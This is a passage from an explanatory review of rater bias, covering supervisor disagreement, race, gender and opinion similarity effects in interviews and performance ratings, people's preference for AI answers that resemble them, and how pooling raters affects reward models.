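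Nobody knows how much of the disagreement between supervisors is legitimate. Jackson and colleagues borrowed a figure from assessment centres, where candidates perform several exercises in front of trained assessors. In two such studies, differences in candidates' performance between exercises accounted for 34% to 38% of the variance. If the same proportion of the systematic differences between supervisors is legitimate, reliability rises from 0.50 to as much as 0.69 in one of their samples and from 0.49 to 0.66 in the other. The calculation shows how much reliability depends on this proportion, but the proportion may not be the same for supervisors at work, who may differ for other reasons than assessors do.

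Some differences between raters that look personal come from the workplace. Ellington and Wilson studied supervisors' ratings in a large state law enforcement organization and found that much of what looks idiosyncratic may reflect differences between organizational units. If supervisors in one unit habitually rate generously, an analyst who ignores units will see each of them as personally lenient. This shared habit may still make their ratings less accurate.

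### Separating leniency from reactions to a person

Suppose one boss gives Dana a 3 when everyone else gives her a 4. The boss may be a harsh rater, or may think less of Dana in particular. If the boss rates nobody else, no statistical method can tell which, because either would produce the same 3. But if the boss also gives a 3 to Omar, who gets a 4 from everyone else, harshness becomes more likely. If the boss gives Omar a 4, the boss probably has a lower opinion of Dana.

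Much of the research on 360-degree reviews has this problem. *The Implications of Unconfounding Multisource Performance Ratings* (Jackson, Michaelides and colleagues, 2020) reports that Hoffman and colleagues picked two raters from each role at random and labelled them 1 and 2, without tracking who they were. If one boss had rated five managers, the analysis would have treated that boss as five different people. The 55% therefore combines raters' general harshness or generosity with their opinions of particular people.

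Jackson and colleagues could separate supervisors' leniency from their reactions to particular managers in data from a British manufacturer, where 244 supervisors rated 392 managers and some supervisors rated more than one. For scores on a single dimension, leniency accounted for 22% of the variance, reactions to particular managers for 34%, and the managers' general performance for 29%. After averaging over dimensions and raters, leniency accounted for 19% and reactions for 29%. Leniency made up about two-fifths of the two effects combined. They could not separate the effects in the other sample, of 342 managers at several companies, where the combined effect was 46% for single dimensions.

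The 2020 paper analysed the same two datasets with all the roles included and found much smaller rater effects, 17% and 6% for single dimensions. Differences between roles accounted for between 31% and 58% of the variance, depending on the sample and how the researchers averaged the scores. Each effect is a share of the total variance, so the percentage attributed to individual raters depends on which other raters the analysis includes. Adding large differences between bosses, peers and clients lowers that percentage.

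### What carries over to AI comparisons

None of these percentages applies directly to people who compare AI answers. A comparison removes leniency, but raters' reactions to particular answers may still have a large effect. In the British manufacturer's data, if leniency were removed, reactions to particular managers would account for about 44% of the remaining variance in ratings of single dimensions, and general performance for about 37%. But a supervisor may form an opinion of a colleague over months, while someone comparing AI answers just reads two pieces of text.

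Murphy and DeShon's defence of disagreement between raters is also weaker for text. Everyone who judges a pair of answers sees the same words, so disagreement cannot come from having watched different behaviour. Raters with different expertise can still notice different things.

Two people choosing at random would agree half the time, so the 73% agreement among InstructGPT's raters amounts to a correlation of roughly 0.46, close to the figures for supervisors. But the figures mean different things, because raters also agree less when a developer shows them answers of nearly equal quality, however alike the raters are.

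Idiosyncratic effects do not all come from similarity between rater and employee. A boss may rate Dana low because of an old quarrel, an unusual idea of leadership or a difference in background, and only the last involves similarity. The analyses by Scullen, Mount, Hoffman, Jackson and their colleagues do not measure how alike raters and employees are. Similarity bias can also be in the part of ratings that raters share. If most of a company's bosses attended the same university and favour its graduates, they will agree about those graduates, and the favouritism will show up in the analysis as good performance or as the bosses' perspective. Similarity bias could therefore be larger than the idiosyncratic share.

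## Whether interviewers and managers favour people like themselves

Studies can test for similarity bias more directly by recording how similar raters are to the people they rate. Most compare an interviewer's race or gender with an applicant's, or a manager's with an employee's. Two theories from social psychology predict, for different reasons, that similarity will raise the rating.

### Two reasons to favour someone similar

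Similarity-attraction theory holds that people like others who share their attitudes. It comes from the psychologist Donn Byrne, who began publishing experiments on it in the early 1960s. Byrne attributed the effect to reinforcement, meaning that people find agreement rewarding and come to like whoever provides it. *A meta-analytic investigation of the processes underlying the similarity-attraction effect* (Montoya and Horton, 2013) contrasts this with an information-processing explanation, in which people use a stranger's attitudes to judge what the stranger is like. If agreement matters only as evidence about the stranger, it should have less effect when people have better evidence.

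Race and gender enter this theory indirectly. People assume that someone of their own race or gender also has similar underlying attributes, according to McCarthy, Van Iddekinge and Campion (2010), in *Are Highly Structured Job Interviews Resistant to Demographic Similarity Effects?*

According to Henri Tajfel and John Turner's social identity theory, people base part of their self-image on the groups they belong to, and they tend to identify with groups that let them think well of themselves. Giving a fellow member a high rating supports that self-image, even if the two people have nothing else in common.

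The theories give different predictions when two people share a group but not attitudes, or the reverse. Suppose a Welsh interviewer meets a Welsh applicant with opposite politics. Social identity theory predicts some favouritism if being Welsh matters to the interviewer. Similarity-attraction theory predicts that any initial warmth will fade once the applicant's politics become clear. An AI answer that expresses a rater's own opinion would appeal to the rater mainly through attraction, while one written in the rater's dialect could also signal a shared group.

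### Experiments on shared attitudes

*Predicting interpersonal attraction toward strangers presented in three different stimulus modes* describes Byrne's standard procedure. Students learned how another undergraduate of the same sex had answered questions about their attitudes, and the researchers controlled those answers. The students then judged the stranger's intelligence, morality and other qualities. They also rated, on seven-point scales, how much they would like the stranger and how much they would like to work with them. The sum of those two ratings, from 2 to 14, was the measure of attraction. In experiments of this kind, attraction rose linearly with the weighted share of rewarding responses, such as agreements.

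Elliot Aronson and Philip Worchel repeated one of the experiments with people who met face to face. Their participants responded to whether the other person seemed to like them, but not to shared attitudes. A later replication used a wider range of agreement and disagreement and found that both mattered. The size of the effect therefore depends on how much the people being compared differ in their attitudes.

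Another early experiment tested whether people overrate the work of someone similar to them, as well as liking that person more. Observers watched a stranger do a task in which wrong answers supposedly brought an electric shock. The stranger was working for the researchers, who had fixed the performance in advance so that every observer saw the same thing. Observers who shared the stranger's attitudes rated the performance more favourably, which is similarity bias in the strict sense because the quality of the performance did not vary.

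Montoya, Horton and Kirchner (2008), in *Is actual similarity necessary for attraction?*, combined 460 effect sizes from 313 laboratory and field investigations. Attraction correlated at 0.47 with actual (measured) similarity and at 0.39 with perceived similarity. The 0.47 correlation is large, corresponding to 22% of the variance in liking, but Byrne's experiments made agreement stand out and gave participants little other information.

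Actual similarity mattered in studies where the two people never interacted, which is close to the position of someone reading an AI answer. Contact may change this. After four-minute conversations at a speed-dating event, perceived similarity predicted romantic liking but actual similarity did not, perhaps because liking someone led people to see that person as similar.

### Interviews

Rand and Wexley (1975) showed 160 undergraduates videotapes of simulated job interviews. McCarthy and colleagues classify the effect of shared race in this experiment as medium. In their review, that means a difference of 0.5 to 0.79 standard deviations, or 6% to 13% of the variance in ratings. An increase of 0.5 standard deviations would move an average applicant above about 69% of the others.

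Race may not have been the only similarity involved. According to a blog summary, *personal characteristics in performance* (2008), the students also filled in a questionnaire about their interests. Barragán Díaz, Ramírez Marín and Medina Díaz (2019), in *The Irony of Choice in Recruitment*, cite the experiment as evidence that perceived similarity in general makes an applicant seem better suited to a job.

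*Effects of race on interview ratings in a situational panel interview* (Prewett-Livingston, Feild and colleagues, 1996) examines interviews for real promotions. Panels of four, drawn from 24 interviewers, rated 153 police officers who wanted to become sergeants. On panels with equal numbers of Black and White members, interviewers gave higher ratings to candidates of their own race. McCarthy and colleagues again class the effect as medium.

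The results from the other panels complicate this finding. On mainly White panels, both Black and White interviewers gave higher ratings to White candidates, so the Black interviewers were not favouring people like themselves. Black candidates seemed to have a similar advantage on mainly Black panels. Interviewers may have been adjusting to their colleagues, which would not affect a rater who works alone.

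*Relational demography and similarity-attraction in interview assessments and subsequent offer decisions* (Goldberg, 2006) covers 311 campus interviews between 45 recruiters and 210 applicants. Shared race improved both the recruiters' assessments and the applicants' chances of an offer, although McCarthy and colleagues class the effect as small. Similarity in age made no difference. For gender, the significant effect favoured applicants who differed from the recruiter. It is unclear whether perceived similarity explains these results. Goldberg reports that the effects of race and gender worked through perceived similarity and liking, but Barragán Díaz and colleagues describe the same research as finding no link between perceived similarity and selection outcomes.

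The 16 earlier studies that McCarthy and colleagues review found effects of race similarity more often than effects of gender similarity. Of the ten that tested gender similarity, nine found no significant effect and one found a small one. Of the eight that tested race similarity, two found a medium effect, three a small one and three no overall effect.

### Performance ratings

Kraiger and Ford (1985), in *A Meta-Analysis of Ratee Race Effects in Performance Ratings*, found that White and Black raters each gave higher average ratings to employees of their own race. They combined 74 studies with White raters, covering 17,159 people, and 14 studies with Black raters, covering 2,428. After statistical corrections, the average correlation between an employee's race and their rating was 0.183 when the raters were White and −0.220 when they were Black. With equal numbers of Black and White employees,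 these correlations would correspond to rating gaps of about 0.37 and 0.45 standard deviations.

The difficulty is that the two groups of raters did not necessarily judge the same people. Let D_W be the average rating of White employees minus that of Black employees when White raters judge them, and D_B the same difference when Black raters do. Then

D_W = G_W + w and D_B = G_B − b

Here w is how much White raters favour White employees, and b is how much Black raters favour Black employees. G_W and G_B are the real differences in average performance among the employees each group of raters judged. If both groups judge the same employees, G_W equals G_B, and subtracting gives D_W − D_B = w + b, the total similarity effect. If they judge different employees, part of the result may reflect real differences between workplaces.

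Sackett and DuBois (1991) therefore looked at employees who had both a Black and a White rater. White raters scored Black employees 0.02 to 0.10 standard deviations lower than Black raters did, while the two groups' scores for White employees differed by no more than 0.003 (quoted in Mracek, 2011, *Locus of Rater-Ratee Race Effects as Influenced by Rating Source*). The total similarity effect, w + b, was only about 0.02 to 0.10 standard deviations.

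*Examination of Race and Sex Effects on Performance Ratings* (Pulakos, White and colleagues, 1989), another large study, analysed ratings of 8,642 US Army soldiers on ten kinds of behaviour. Some effects of race and sex were statistically significant, but they explained very little of the variance. The results were similar when the researchers compared one Black and one White rater's judgments of the same soldier.

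Rotundo and Sackett (1999), in *Effect of rater race on conclusions regarding differential prediction*, examined whether ability tests underpredict how well Black employees perform. If White supervisors underrate Black employees, their ratings could hide this underprediction. The researchers therefore compared results when White supervisors rated everyone with those when each employee had a supervisor of the same race. They found no evidence in either case that the tests were biased against Black employees. This counts against a large bias among White supervisors, but it does not measure similarity bias itself.

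Same-race favouritism varied with the rater's race and role in *Rater-Ratee Race Effects in Developmental Performance Ratings of Managers* (Mount, Sytsma and colleagues, 1997), a large study of 360-degree reviews by more than 20,000 bosses, 50,000 peers and 40,000 subordinates. Black raters in all three roles favoured managers of their own race. White bosses did too, but White subordinates did not, and the result for White peers depended on the analysis. Black raters were also more lenient than White raters towards managers of both races, especially Black managers.

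Even when the same people are rated twice, we cannot tell from the sum w + b which group of raters is biased. White raters may score Black employees too low, or Black raters may score them too high. In a master's thesis, Mracek used tests of technical knowledge and proficiency as an independent standard. Supervisors from the majority group overrated minority employees rather than underrating them, and peers overrated them more. But the tests covered only technical performance, so the ratings may have reflected strengths that the tests missed.

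In *The existence and nature of racial bias in supervisory ratings*, Stauffer and Buckley (2005) re-examined the data behind the view that supervisors are unbiased and concluded that racial bias may well exist and matter in practice. A typical effect of 0.05 standard deviations would move an average employee only from the 50th to the 52nd percentile. But Mracek notes that early ratings affect later promotions, so small disadvantages can add up over a career.

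### Why the results differ

Small studies and laboratory experiments give widely varying results, while most large field studies find small effects or none. Sampling error explains much of the variation. Suppose a study has 153 candidates, half of whom share their interviewer's race, and the true effect is 0.2 standard deviations. The standard error is about 2/√153, or 0.16, so 95% of such studies would estimate an effect between −0.12 and 0.52. *An Investigation of Race and Sex Similarity Effects in Interviews* (Sacco, Scheu and colleagues, 2003) covered 12,203 applicants and found no similarity effect. With that many applicants, the range would be 0.16 to 0.24.

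These ranges are optimistic because they ignore the number of interviewers. Simulations in *Differential Prediction* show that the proportion of raters from each race and the total sample size strongly affect a study's ability to detect bias. But sampling error alone should produce underestimates as often as overestimates, so it would make small studies look too positive on average only if null results were less likely to be published.

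Another explanation, which seems plausible but has only weak evidence behind it, is that students in a laboratory have little reason to judge carefully because nobody gets or loses a job. The police interviews had real consequences and still showed a medium effect. Kraiger and Ford found race effects more likely in the field, particularly where Black employees were a small share of the workforce. All four laboratory studies in the review by McCarthy and colleagues that found no effect were about gender, so counting laboratory and field results partly compares gender with race. If weak incentives do increase the bias, laboratory studies may be the better guide to people who are paid to compare AI answers and aren't affected by the result.

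Statistical methods may also exaggerate similarity effects. Many older studies used a form of analysis of variance that treats ratings by the same interviewer as independent. If a harsh White interviewer happens to see mostly Black candidates, the low scores can look like many separate signs of racial bias. McCarthy and colleagues used multilevel models, which account for ratings coming from the same interviewer, and also found no meaningful similarity effect. However, their interviews were highly structured, which may itself limit the bias. The older methods also produced very small effects in the Army data, so the choice of method cannot explain all the differences between studies.

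Sampling error is the best-supported of the three explanations, and the large studies make a big general effect of shared race or gender unlikely. They provide much less evidence about shared opinions.

### Race and gender are poor substitutes for opinions and style

Employers record race and gender, so field researchers can check whether raters and applicants match on these traits across thousands of raters. Employers rarely know whether an interviewer and an applicant agree about politics or write in the same way. Suppose shared opinions correlate at 0.30 with ratings, and shared race correlates at 0.20 with shared opinions. If shared race has no effect of its own, it will correlate at only 0.06 with ratings (0.30 × 0.20). A study of race could then find almost nothing even though shared opinions had a substantial effect.

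The few studies of other kinds of similarity are mostly small. *Similarity Bias and Ratings of Applicants* (1998) matched 108 recruiters and student applicants on their self-reported backgrounds and experience, and found that similarity had no effect on ratings of how well prepared the students were. But a study of that size would miss a true correlation of 0.2 about 45% of the time.

Barragán Díaz and colleagues tested the effect of similarity in written material. In their first experiment, 42 master's students in human resources each read two résumés with equivalent qualifications, one of which contained the student's own surname or birthdate. The analysis covered the 36 who noticed the match. Sharing a surname made students feel more similar to the applicant than sharing a birthdate did, and students who felt more similar tended to like the applicant more. The estimated indirect effect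 on liking, through felt similarity, was small and only just distinguishable from zero. Across their experiments, the researchers also found that a shared detail made recruiters feel less similar to the applicant when the job was unattractive.

In an experiment by Jussim, Coleman and Lerch (1987), White judges evaluated job applicants who differed in race, dialect and personal appearance. Dialect and appearance both affected the ratings more than race did, and on average the judges rated Black applicants higher than White applicants. An analysis of race alone would therefore have missed most of what influenced the judges. But because all the judges were White, the experiment cannot show whether they preferred speech like their own or speech that employers of any background would have rewarded.

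## Whether people prefer AI answers that resemble them

Researchers can instruct an AI assistant to adopt a participant's opinions or way of writing. Such experiments provide good evidence that people think better of an assistant that shares their opinions. The results for personality are mixed, and people sometimes clearly prefer an answer whose style or dialect is less like their own. Much of the evidence comes from people who talked to an assistant and then rated it, whereas paid raters usually read two answers and pick one.

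### Shared opinions

In *Bytes of a Feather*, Eder, Lechner and Jakesch (2025) asked 1,000 people in the United Kingdom to discuss a topic with an AI assistant. Participants first answered a questionnaire on extroversion and gave their opinion on one of five topics, such as higher taxes on the rich or animal research. The researchers then randomly assigned each person a version of GPT-5 that argued for one side and behaved like either an extrovert or an introvert. After three to five minutes of chat, participants rated the assistant's competence, trustworthiness, warmth and persuasiveness, as well as their own satisfaction. The researchers preregistered their hypotheses and analysis plan before collecting data.

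Participants tended to rate an assistant higher when it shared their opinion. The correlation between their support for a proposal and how competent they found the assistant was 0.23 when it argued for the proposal and −0.20 when it argued against. For trust, the correlations were 0.29 and −0.24. Even if one side's arguments were better, that cannot explain why the correlations changed sign with the assistant's position.

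The effect is modest for any one person. Someone whose support for a proposal is one standard deviation above average would rate the agreeing assistant's competence about 0.43 standard deviations higher than the disagreeing assistant's (0.23 + 0.20). If two people with that opinion each talked to a different assistant, the person with the agreeing one would give the higher rating about 62% of the time.

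It is harder to say whether this is bias in the strict sense. The topics have no agreed answer, and someone who is confident in a view may reasonably take agreement as a sign of competence. But supporters and opponents cannot both be right about which assistant is more competent, and ratings of warmth also followed opinions. The researchers measured opinions again after the chat, which allows a rough check on the persuasiveness ratings. Participants rated the assistant that agreed with them as more persuasive, yet their opinions moved further towards the assistant when it disagreed with them. This is partly because people who already agree have less room to move. Still, the ratings were a poor guide to actual persuasion, and their errors favoured the assistant that shared the participant's opinion.

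Each participant in this study talked with only one assistant instead of comparing two, and a mismatch meant several minutes of argument. The effect could be weaker for a paid rater, who only has to read an answer they disagree with. It could also be stronger, because a difference of opinion is easier to notice when two answers are side by side.

Earlier research on preference data suggests the same. Sharma and colleagues (2023) analysed which features of an answer predicted people's choices, and *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) cites this work as evidence that people prefer answers that agree with the user. The models involved are now old, and an answer that agrees with the user does not always resemble the rater.

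### Shared personality

Eder and colleagues found no such preference for a shared personality. Introverts and extroverts gave the extroverted assistant similar ratings, but introverts rated the introverted assistant lower than extroverts did. Participants' extroversion correlated between 0.18 and 0.26 with their satisfaction with the introverted assistant and their ratings of its competence, trustworthiness and warmth. Eder and colleagues suggest that introverts found it hard to keep a conversation going with a hesitant partner. Introverts also felt less similar to the introverted assistant than extroverts did, so they did not perceive the resemblance the researchers intended.

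Castiello, Pitliya and colleagues reached a different conclusion in *Affiliation in human-AI interactions is based on shared psychological traits* (2026). They recruited 100 people for each of three experiments. Participants chatted with two versions of an OpenAI model, knowing that both were AI, and then rated their sense of affiliation with each.

In the first experiment, one version wrote like an anxious person and the other like a calm one. On average, participants felt closer to the calm version, but the more anxious they were, the closer they felt to the anxious one (a correlation of 0.30). In the second experiment, participants who were more extroverted felt closer to an extroverted version (a correlation of 0.28), but extroversion made no difference to how participants felt about an introverted version.

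The third experiment was preregistered and tested similarity more directly. Participants filled in a questionnaire on the Big Five, the five broad traits that psychologists most often use to describe personality. One chatbot then adopted the participant's profile and the other adopted its exact opposite. On average, participants felt 0.57 standard deviations closer to the chatbot that mirrored them, and 64% gave it the higher score.

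The affiliation score measures how close participants felt to a chatbot, which is different from whether they preferred its answers. It averages their ratings of six statements, two of which are directly about whether the chatbot seemed similar to them or different. The others cover enjoyment, distance, feeling understood and willingness to chat again. A participant who merely noticed the resemblance would give the mirroring chatbot a higher score without thinking its answers were any better.

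The mirroring chatbot may also have been more pleasant to talk to. It wrote more positive messages and fewer negative ones than the opposite chatbot, presumably because many participants had described themselves as friendly and calm. If everyone preferred a friendly chatbot and 64% of participants were friendly, 64% would prefer the chatbot that mirrored them even if similarity had no effect. More agreeable participants did prefer the mirroring chatbot more strongly, as this explanation predicts.

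Differences in method probably explain much of the conflict between the two sets of results. Eder and colleagues varied a single trait, set up a debate, and asked participants to judge qualities such as competence. Castiello and colleagues varied all five traits in their third experiment and told the models to write like someone chatting with a friend. They asked participants to find out whether they would get along with the AI if it were a real person. Their participants also met both versions, which made the contrast easier to see.

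The two studies' results on extroversion conflict less than they seem to, because introverts did not favour the introverted version in either study. The remaining conflict comes from a correlation of 0.21 between people's extroversion and how much they favoured the extroverted version. This was measured among only 97 people, so the true value could be anywhere from about 0.01 to 0.39. The larger experiment is probably the better guide for raters who judge whether an answer is helpful, and it suggests that shared personality matters little.

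### Writing style

*How Stylistic Similarity Shapes Preferences in Dialogue Dataset* (Numaya, Moriya et al., 2025) introduced DUO, a dataset of 314 conversations between 39 crowdworkers and either GPT-4o or Llama 3.1. The workers described an emotional experience in half of the conversations and asked about a topic such as the piano in the other half. After each conversation, they rated from 1 to 5 how much they liked it and how similar the system's speaking style was to their own. The two ratings correlated at 0.75 in the emotional conversations and 0.67 in the factual ones, which looks like a very strong preference for one's own style.

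Much of that correlation may arise because the same person gave both ratings. Suppose a worker's general impression of a conversation accounts for 70% of the variance in each rating, and the rest is specific to the question. The two ratings will then correlate at 0.70 even if style has no effect on liking. This is called the halo effect, and other ratings in the dataset suggest that it occurred here. Liking correlated just as strongly with how empathetic (0.74) or engaging (0.80) the worker found the system. One worker described a surprise birthday party, received replies such as "That's awesome!", and gave the system the top score for similarity. Three outsiders who read the same conversation gave an average similarity score of 2.67.

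Numaya and colleagues had outsiders judge 96 of the conversations in this way. Their similarity ratings correlated with the workers' liking at −0.19 in the emotional conversations and 0.19 in the factual ones, and neither figure differs reliably from zero. This is weak evidence that measured similarity has no effect, because the outsiders hardly agreed with one another. Their agreement was −0.07 and 0.09, respectively, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. Averaging three judges whose agreement is 0.09 gives a reliability of roughly 0.23, so even a perfect relationship with liking would produce a correlation of at most about 0.48. GPT-4o's similarity estimates correlated slightly more strongly with liking in the factual conversations, at 0.27.

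Changing the style on purpose would be a better test. The researchers told some systems to match the worker's style and others to differ from it, and gave the rest no instruction about style. This had little consistent effect on how similar the workers felt the system was, on the scale from 1 to 5:

| Conversation and model | Told to differ | No instruction | Told to match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional, GPT-4o | 3.60 | 2.61 | 3.59 |
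| Emotional, Llama 3.1 | 3.57 | 3.32 | 3.38 |
| Factual, GPT-4o | 3.71 | 3.74 | 3.86 |
| Factual, Llama 3.1 | 3.87 | 3.89 | 4.13 |

Telling a system to match the worker rather than differ from them raised felt similarity by only 0.05 points on average. Each figure comes from about 26 conversations, so gaps of 0.3 can easily arise by chance. The paper does not compare how much workers liked the conversations under each instruction or state that the researchers assigned the instructions at random. We therefore cannot tell from this comparison whether a matching style makes people like an answer more.

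### When people prefer less resemblance

Some people do not want an assistant to write the way they do, at least in some situations. In *My LLM might Mimic AAE*, Sandoval, Acquaye and colleagues (2025) surveyed 104 Black Americans about African American English, a variety of English with its own grammar. For each of seven situations, participants said whether an AI system should use African American English, use mainstream American English, adapt automatically to the user or let the user switch. They could also state no preference.

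The most popular choices were mainstream English and the option to switch. Participants favoured mainstream English for email and were more open to automatic adaptation in text messages. Sandoval and colleagues point out that discrimination at school and work has given speakers good reason to be careful where they use the dialect. In the similarity model, the same person's weight b_i may therefore be positive in a casual chat and negative in a formal setting. However, these results only show what participants said they wanted, and the email question was about a tool that completes messages the user will send to someone else.

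A model that imitates a dialect badly may also put off the people who speak it. A separate group of 228 Black Americans judged text that included African American English written by three models. On average they found it authentic and inoffensive, but they leaned slightly towards rating Llama 3's imitations of Twitter posts as mocking.

In *DialectLLM* (Vicinanza et al., 2026), native speakers from Australia, India, Ireland, Nigeria, the Philippines and Scotland chose between two versions of an assistant's reply in their own variety of English. One version used only the grammatical features that native annotators had considered suitable for an AI model. The other used the grammar of ordinary speakers, such as "ye" or "youse" for "you". The speakers preferred the assistant-like version in 80.65% of pairs and the user-like version in 4.23%, with no clear preference in the rest. The gap was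 widest for Irish English (99% to 1%) and narrowest for Indian English (53% to 6%). Speakers commented that people might use such informal grammar themselves but an assistant should avoid it.

This is strong evidence against the idea that raters simply choose whichever answer sounds most like them. It does not rule out a milder preference, because both versions used local vocabulary and spelling, and neither was in standard American English. An Irish rater might reject "youse" and still favour "organise" over "organize". The user-like replies may also have been a caricature, since a language model produced them by applying grammatical rules one at a time, and some speakers found the results exaggerated. Only three people judged each dialect.

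Raters may even prefer answers that sound less human. Cheng, Yu and Jurafsky (2025), in *HUMT DUMT*, used GPT-2, an early language model, to calculate how much more probable a text is after "He said" or "She said" than after "It said". A higher score means a more human-like tone. In five preference datasets, the preferred answers had lower scores on average. The difference was largest in PRISM, at about 4%, although people there did not show this preference when just exchanging greetings with the model.

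The researchers compared answers to the same prompt, but the answers could still differ in quality. In one pair, a user asked a chatbot how old it was. The chatbot said it was an AI without a physical form in the winning answer and claimed to be 30 years old in the losing one, which was more human-like but also false.

In a more controlled test, Cheng and colleagues trained a model to sound less human and had people compare its answers with the original model's on 500 prompts. People preferred the less human answer for 40% of the prompts and the original for 36%, a difference that could be due to chance. Some people disliked the original model's pleasantries and pretended feelings, while others found that model friendly and engaging.

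An answer can also sound human without sounding like the particular rater who reads it. In PRISM, preferences about tone did not vary significantly with participants' race, gender, age or familiarity with language models. Many raters therefore seem to share the dislike of a human-like tone, and we can learn little from it about whether each rater favours their own way of writing.

### How much choices vary between people

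If people favour answers that share their opinions or style, information about them should help predict their choices. Chen and colleagues looked for this pattern in PRISM, using 29,347 answers rated by 1,396 participants. PRISM participants rated competing answers to each opening message, which is close to a comparison task.

Before their conversations, participants rated how important it was that an AI model reflect their values or cultural perspectives. The average was 54 out of 100, the lowest of the seven qualities analyzed, while helpfulness averaged 90. After choosing an answer, participants rated each quality as a reason for their choice. Shared values averaged 67 and was the only quality rated higher as a reason than as a general priority. People may care more about shared values in practice than they expect to. But participants could mark a reason as not applicable, which removes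 some low scores from the average, and many of the conversations were designed to be about values.

Chen and colleagues also measured how close each answer was in meaning to the participant's self-description. In later turns, where participants scored two answers from the same model, this closeness had practically no effect. An increase of one standard deviation in closeness lowered the score by 0.01 points on a 100-point scale, while the same increase in length raised it by 1.84 points. This is a weak test of shared opinions, because a self-description such as "retired nurse who loves gardening" gives little basis for telling whether an answer about taxes agrees with the person.

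Participants differed consistently in some tastes, especially for length, but mostly in how strong those tastes were. In the opening answers, an extra standard deviation of length raised the score by 5.56 points on average. Among participants who asked for shorter answers one standard deviation more often than average, it still raised the score by about 4.8 points.

The researchers then tried to predict participants' choices in conversations set aside for testing. The most useful information about the individual improved accuracy by only 0.13 percentage points, while a better model of what people like in general improved it by 1.11 points. The median participant had six conversations, too few to estimate individual tastes well, so differences between people may be larger than the 0.13-point gain suggests.

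*Personalized Benchmarking* (Gârbacea, Wang and Tan, 2026) reports much greater variation among people who voted between pairs of answers on Chatbot Arena. The researchers selected 115 people with at least 25 votes each and ranked the models separately for each person. The personal rankings had an average correlation with the overall ranking of 0.43 using Elo ratings, which adjust scores a little after every vote, and 0.04 using Bradley-Terry scores. The researchers conclude that overall rankings are misleading for most people.

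The dataset has too few votes per person to support that conclusion. Each person had an average of 59 queries, and the dataset covers 20 models, so a person saw each model only about six times. A model that wins half of its comparisons in the long run will win two or fewer out of six about a third of the time. Personal rankings would therefore differ widely even if everyone had the same taste. Bradley-Terry scores are especially unreliable with so few votes, because a model that never loses gets an infinitely high score unless the software imposes a limit. Both methods used the same votes, so the gap between 0.43 and 0.04 must come from the methods, not the voters.

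Some of the variation probably comes from what people ask. A programmer and a novelist may prefer different models because they need different things, even if they like the same style of writing. Gârbacea and colleagues could partly predict a person's Elo ranking of models from the topics and writing style of their queries, with 35% less error than guessing the average ranking for everyone. But they tested this on only 18 people, the same 18 they had used to choose the design of their prediction model, which makes the result look better than it would be for new people. They did not test whether people favour models that write like them.

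In PRISM, shared opinions may also have had little chance to influence choices, because chatbots often avoid taking sides. Cheng and colleagues quote two models' answers to a question about whether trans women should compete in women's sports. One model replied that it had no definitive view, and the other described the debate as complex. A rater with firm views on either side would have found neither opening much closer to their own position. Eder and colleagues instructed the assistants in their experiment to take a side, so their result applies most directly to pairs in which the two answers express different opinions. The overall effect on a preference dataset depends on how many such pairs it contains.

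## When pooling many raters cancels the bias

Developers train reward models on the choices of dozens or hundreds of people, partly in the hope that individual quirks will cancel out. According to Ghafouri and colleagues, one unstated assumption of RLHF is that combining the choices of raters who disagree recovers the true signal. For similarity bias, this assumption holds only if the pool of raters is balanced in a particular way.

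### Averaging over the pool

Let D_i again be the amount that similarity adds to y's advantage over y′ in rater i's eyes. Let Q be the real difference in quality, and leave other tastes aside. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, rater i picks y with probability sigmoid(Q + D_i). A reward model that fits the whole pool's choices exactly learns the score gap

r(y) − r(y′) = logit( average of sigmoid(Q + D_i) over the raters ), where logit(p) = log(p / (1 − p))

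When Q and the D_i are small, this is close to Q plus the average D_i. The error is then roughly the average D_i, which is zero only if the raters who lean towards y offset those who lean towards y′.

In a hypothetical comparison, two answers are equally good, but one is in style A and the other in style B. Of the raters, 70% write in style A and 30% in style B. Each rater favours their own style by 0.4 in log-odds, so they pick it about 60% of the time. The pooled win rate for A is 0.7 × 0.599 + 0.3 × 0.401, or about 54%, and the reward gap is logit(0.54), or about 0.16. If the two groups were the same size, the win rate would be 50% and the gap would be zero.

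Equal numbers cancel the bias only if both groups favour their own style equally strongly. If half the raters favour style A by 0.6 and the other half favour style B by 0.2, the gap is about 0.19 in favour of A. Conversely, the 70/30 pool would balance if the minority favoured its own style by 1.0. A pool can also be balanced on one trait and unbalanced on another. For example, it might have equal numbers of conservatives and liberals, nearly all of whom write formal English.

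### More labels and more raters

As in the earlier example of stressed raters, collecting more choices from the same pool only makes the estimate of 54% more precise. With 100 choices between equally good answers in the two styles, the 95% margin of error is about 10 percentage points, so the leaning can't be distinguished from chance. With 10,000 choices, the margin is 1 point, and the reward model can learn the leaning reliably.

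Hiring more raters helps if the imbalance arose by chance in a small pool. Suppose the population divides evenly between the two styles and a developer recruits 40 people at random. About 27% of the time, at least 24 of them will share a style, which produces a gap of 0.08 or more. A larger random sample would bring the pool closer to balance, but recruiting more people through a channel that attracts mostly style A writers would not.

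In their argument about stress, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk separate a persistent shift, which survives pooling even when every rater works independently, from correlation between raters. Raters who share a vendor, a schedule or the same upsetting material may shift together. The effective number of independent raters is then

N / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

where N is the total number of raters, n the size of each cluster and ρ the correlation within a cluster. For 1,000 raters in clusters of 200 with a correlation of 0.1, the result is about 48. The correlation makes the average shift harder to estimate but does not change its size. This is a hypothesis without data: researchers have not measured ρ among people who compare AI answers, and most of the evidence of strain comes from content moderation.

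### How the reward model weighs different raters

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for information that the reward model never receives, such as who made each choice. The paper proves that when there is hidden context, the model ranks answers by their Borda count, a quantity from voting theory equal to the average probability that a rater prefers an answer to the alternatives. The proof assumes unlimited data, comparisons spread evenly over all pairs, and a model flexible enough to assign any scores.

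Voting gives little weight to how much a choice matters to someone. In an example from the paper, a company trains a college admissions assistant on its customers' choices. Most customers have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for poorer students, so the assistant learns to mention it less. As an illustration, suppose 80% of raters prefer the answer without the grant by 1 in log-odds, while 20% prefer the answer with it by 10. On average, raters favour mentioning the grant by 1.2, but the answer without it wins 58% of comparisons because each rater can choose only one answer per comparison, however strong their preference.

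Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the learned ranking matches the average preference if differences between raters affect each answer independently and with the same distribution. Similarity bias breaks this condition because a rater who gives extra credit to style A gives none to style B. The learned ranking may still match the average preference, as it does in the 70/30 example, but the theorem no longer guarantees it. The researchers also prove that no method can always recover the average preference from comparisons alone.

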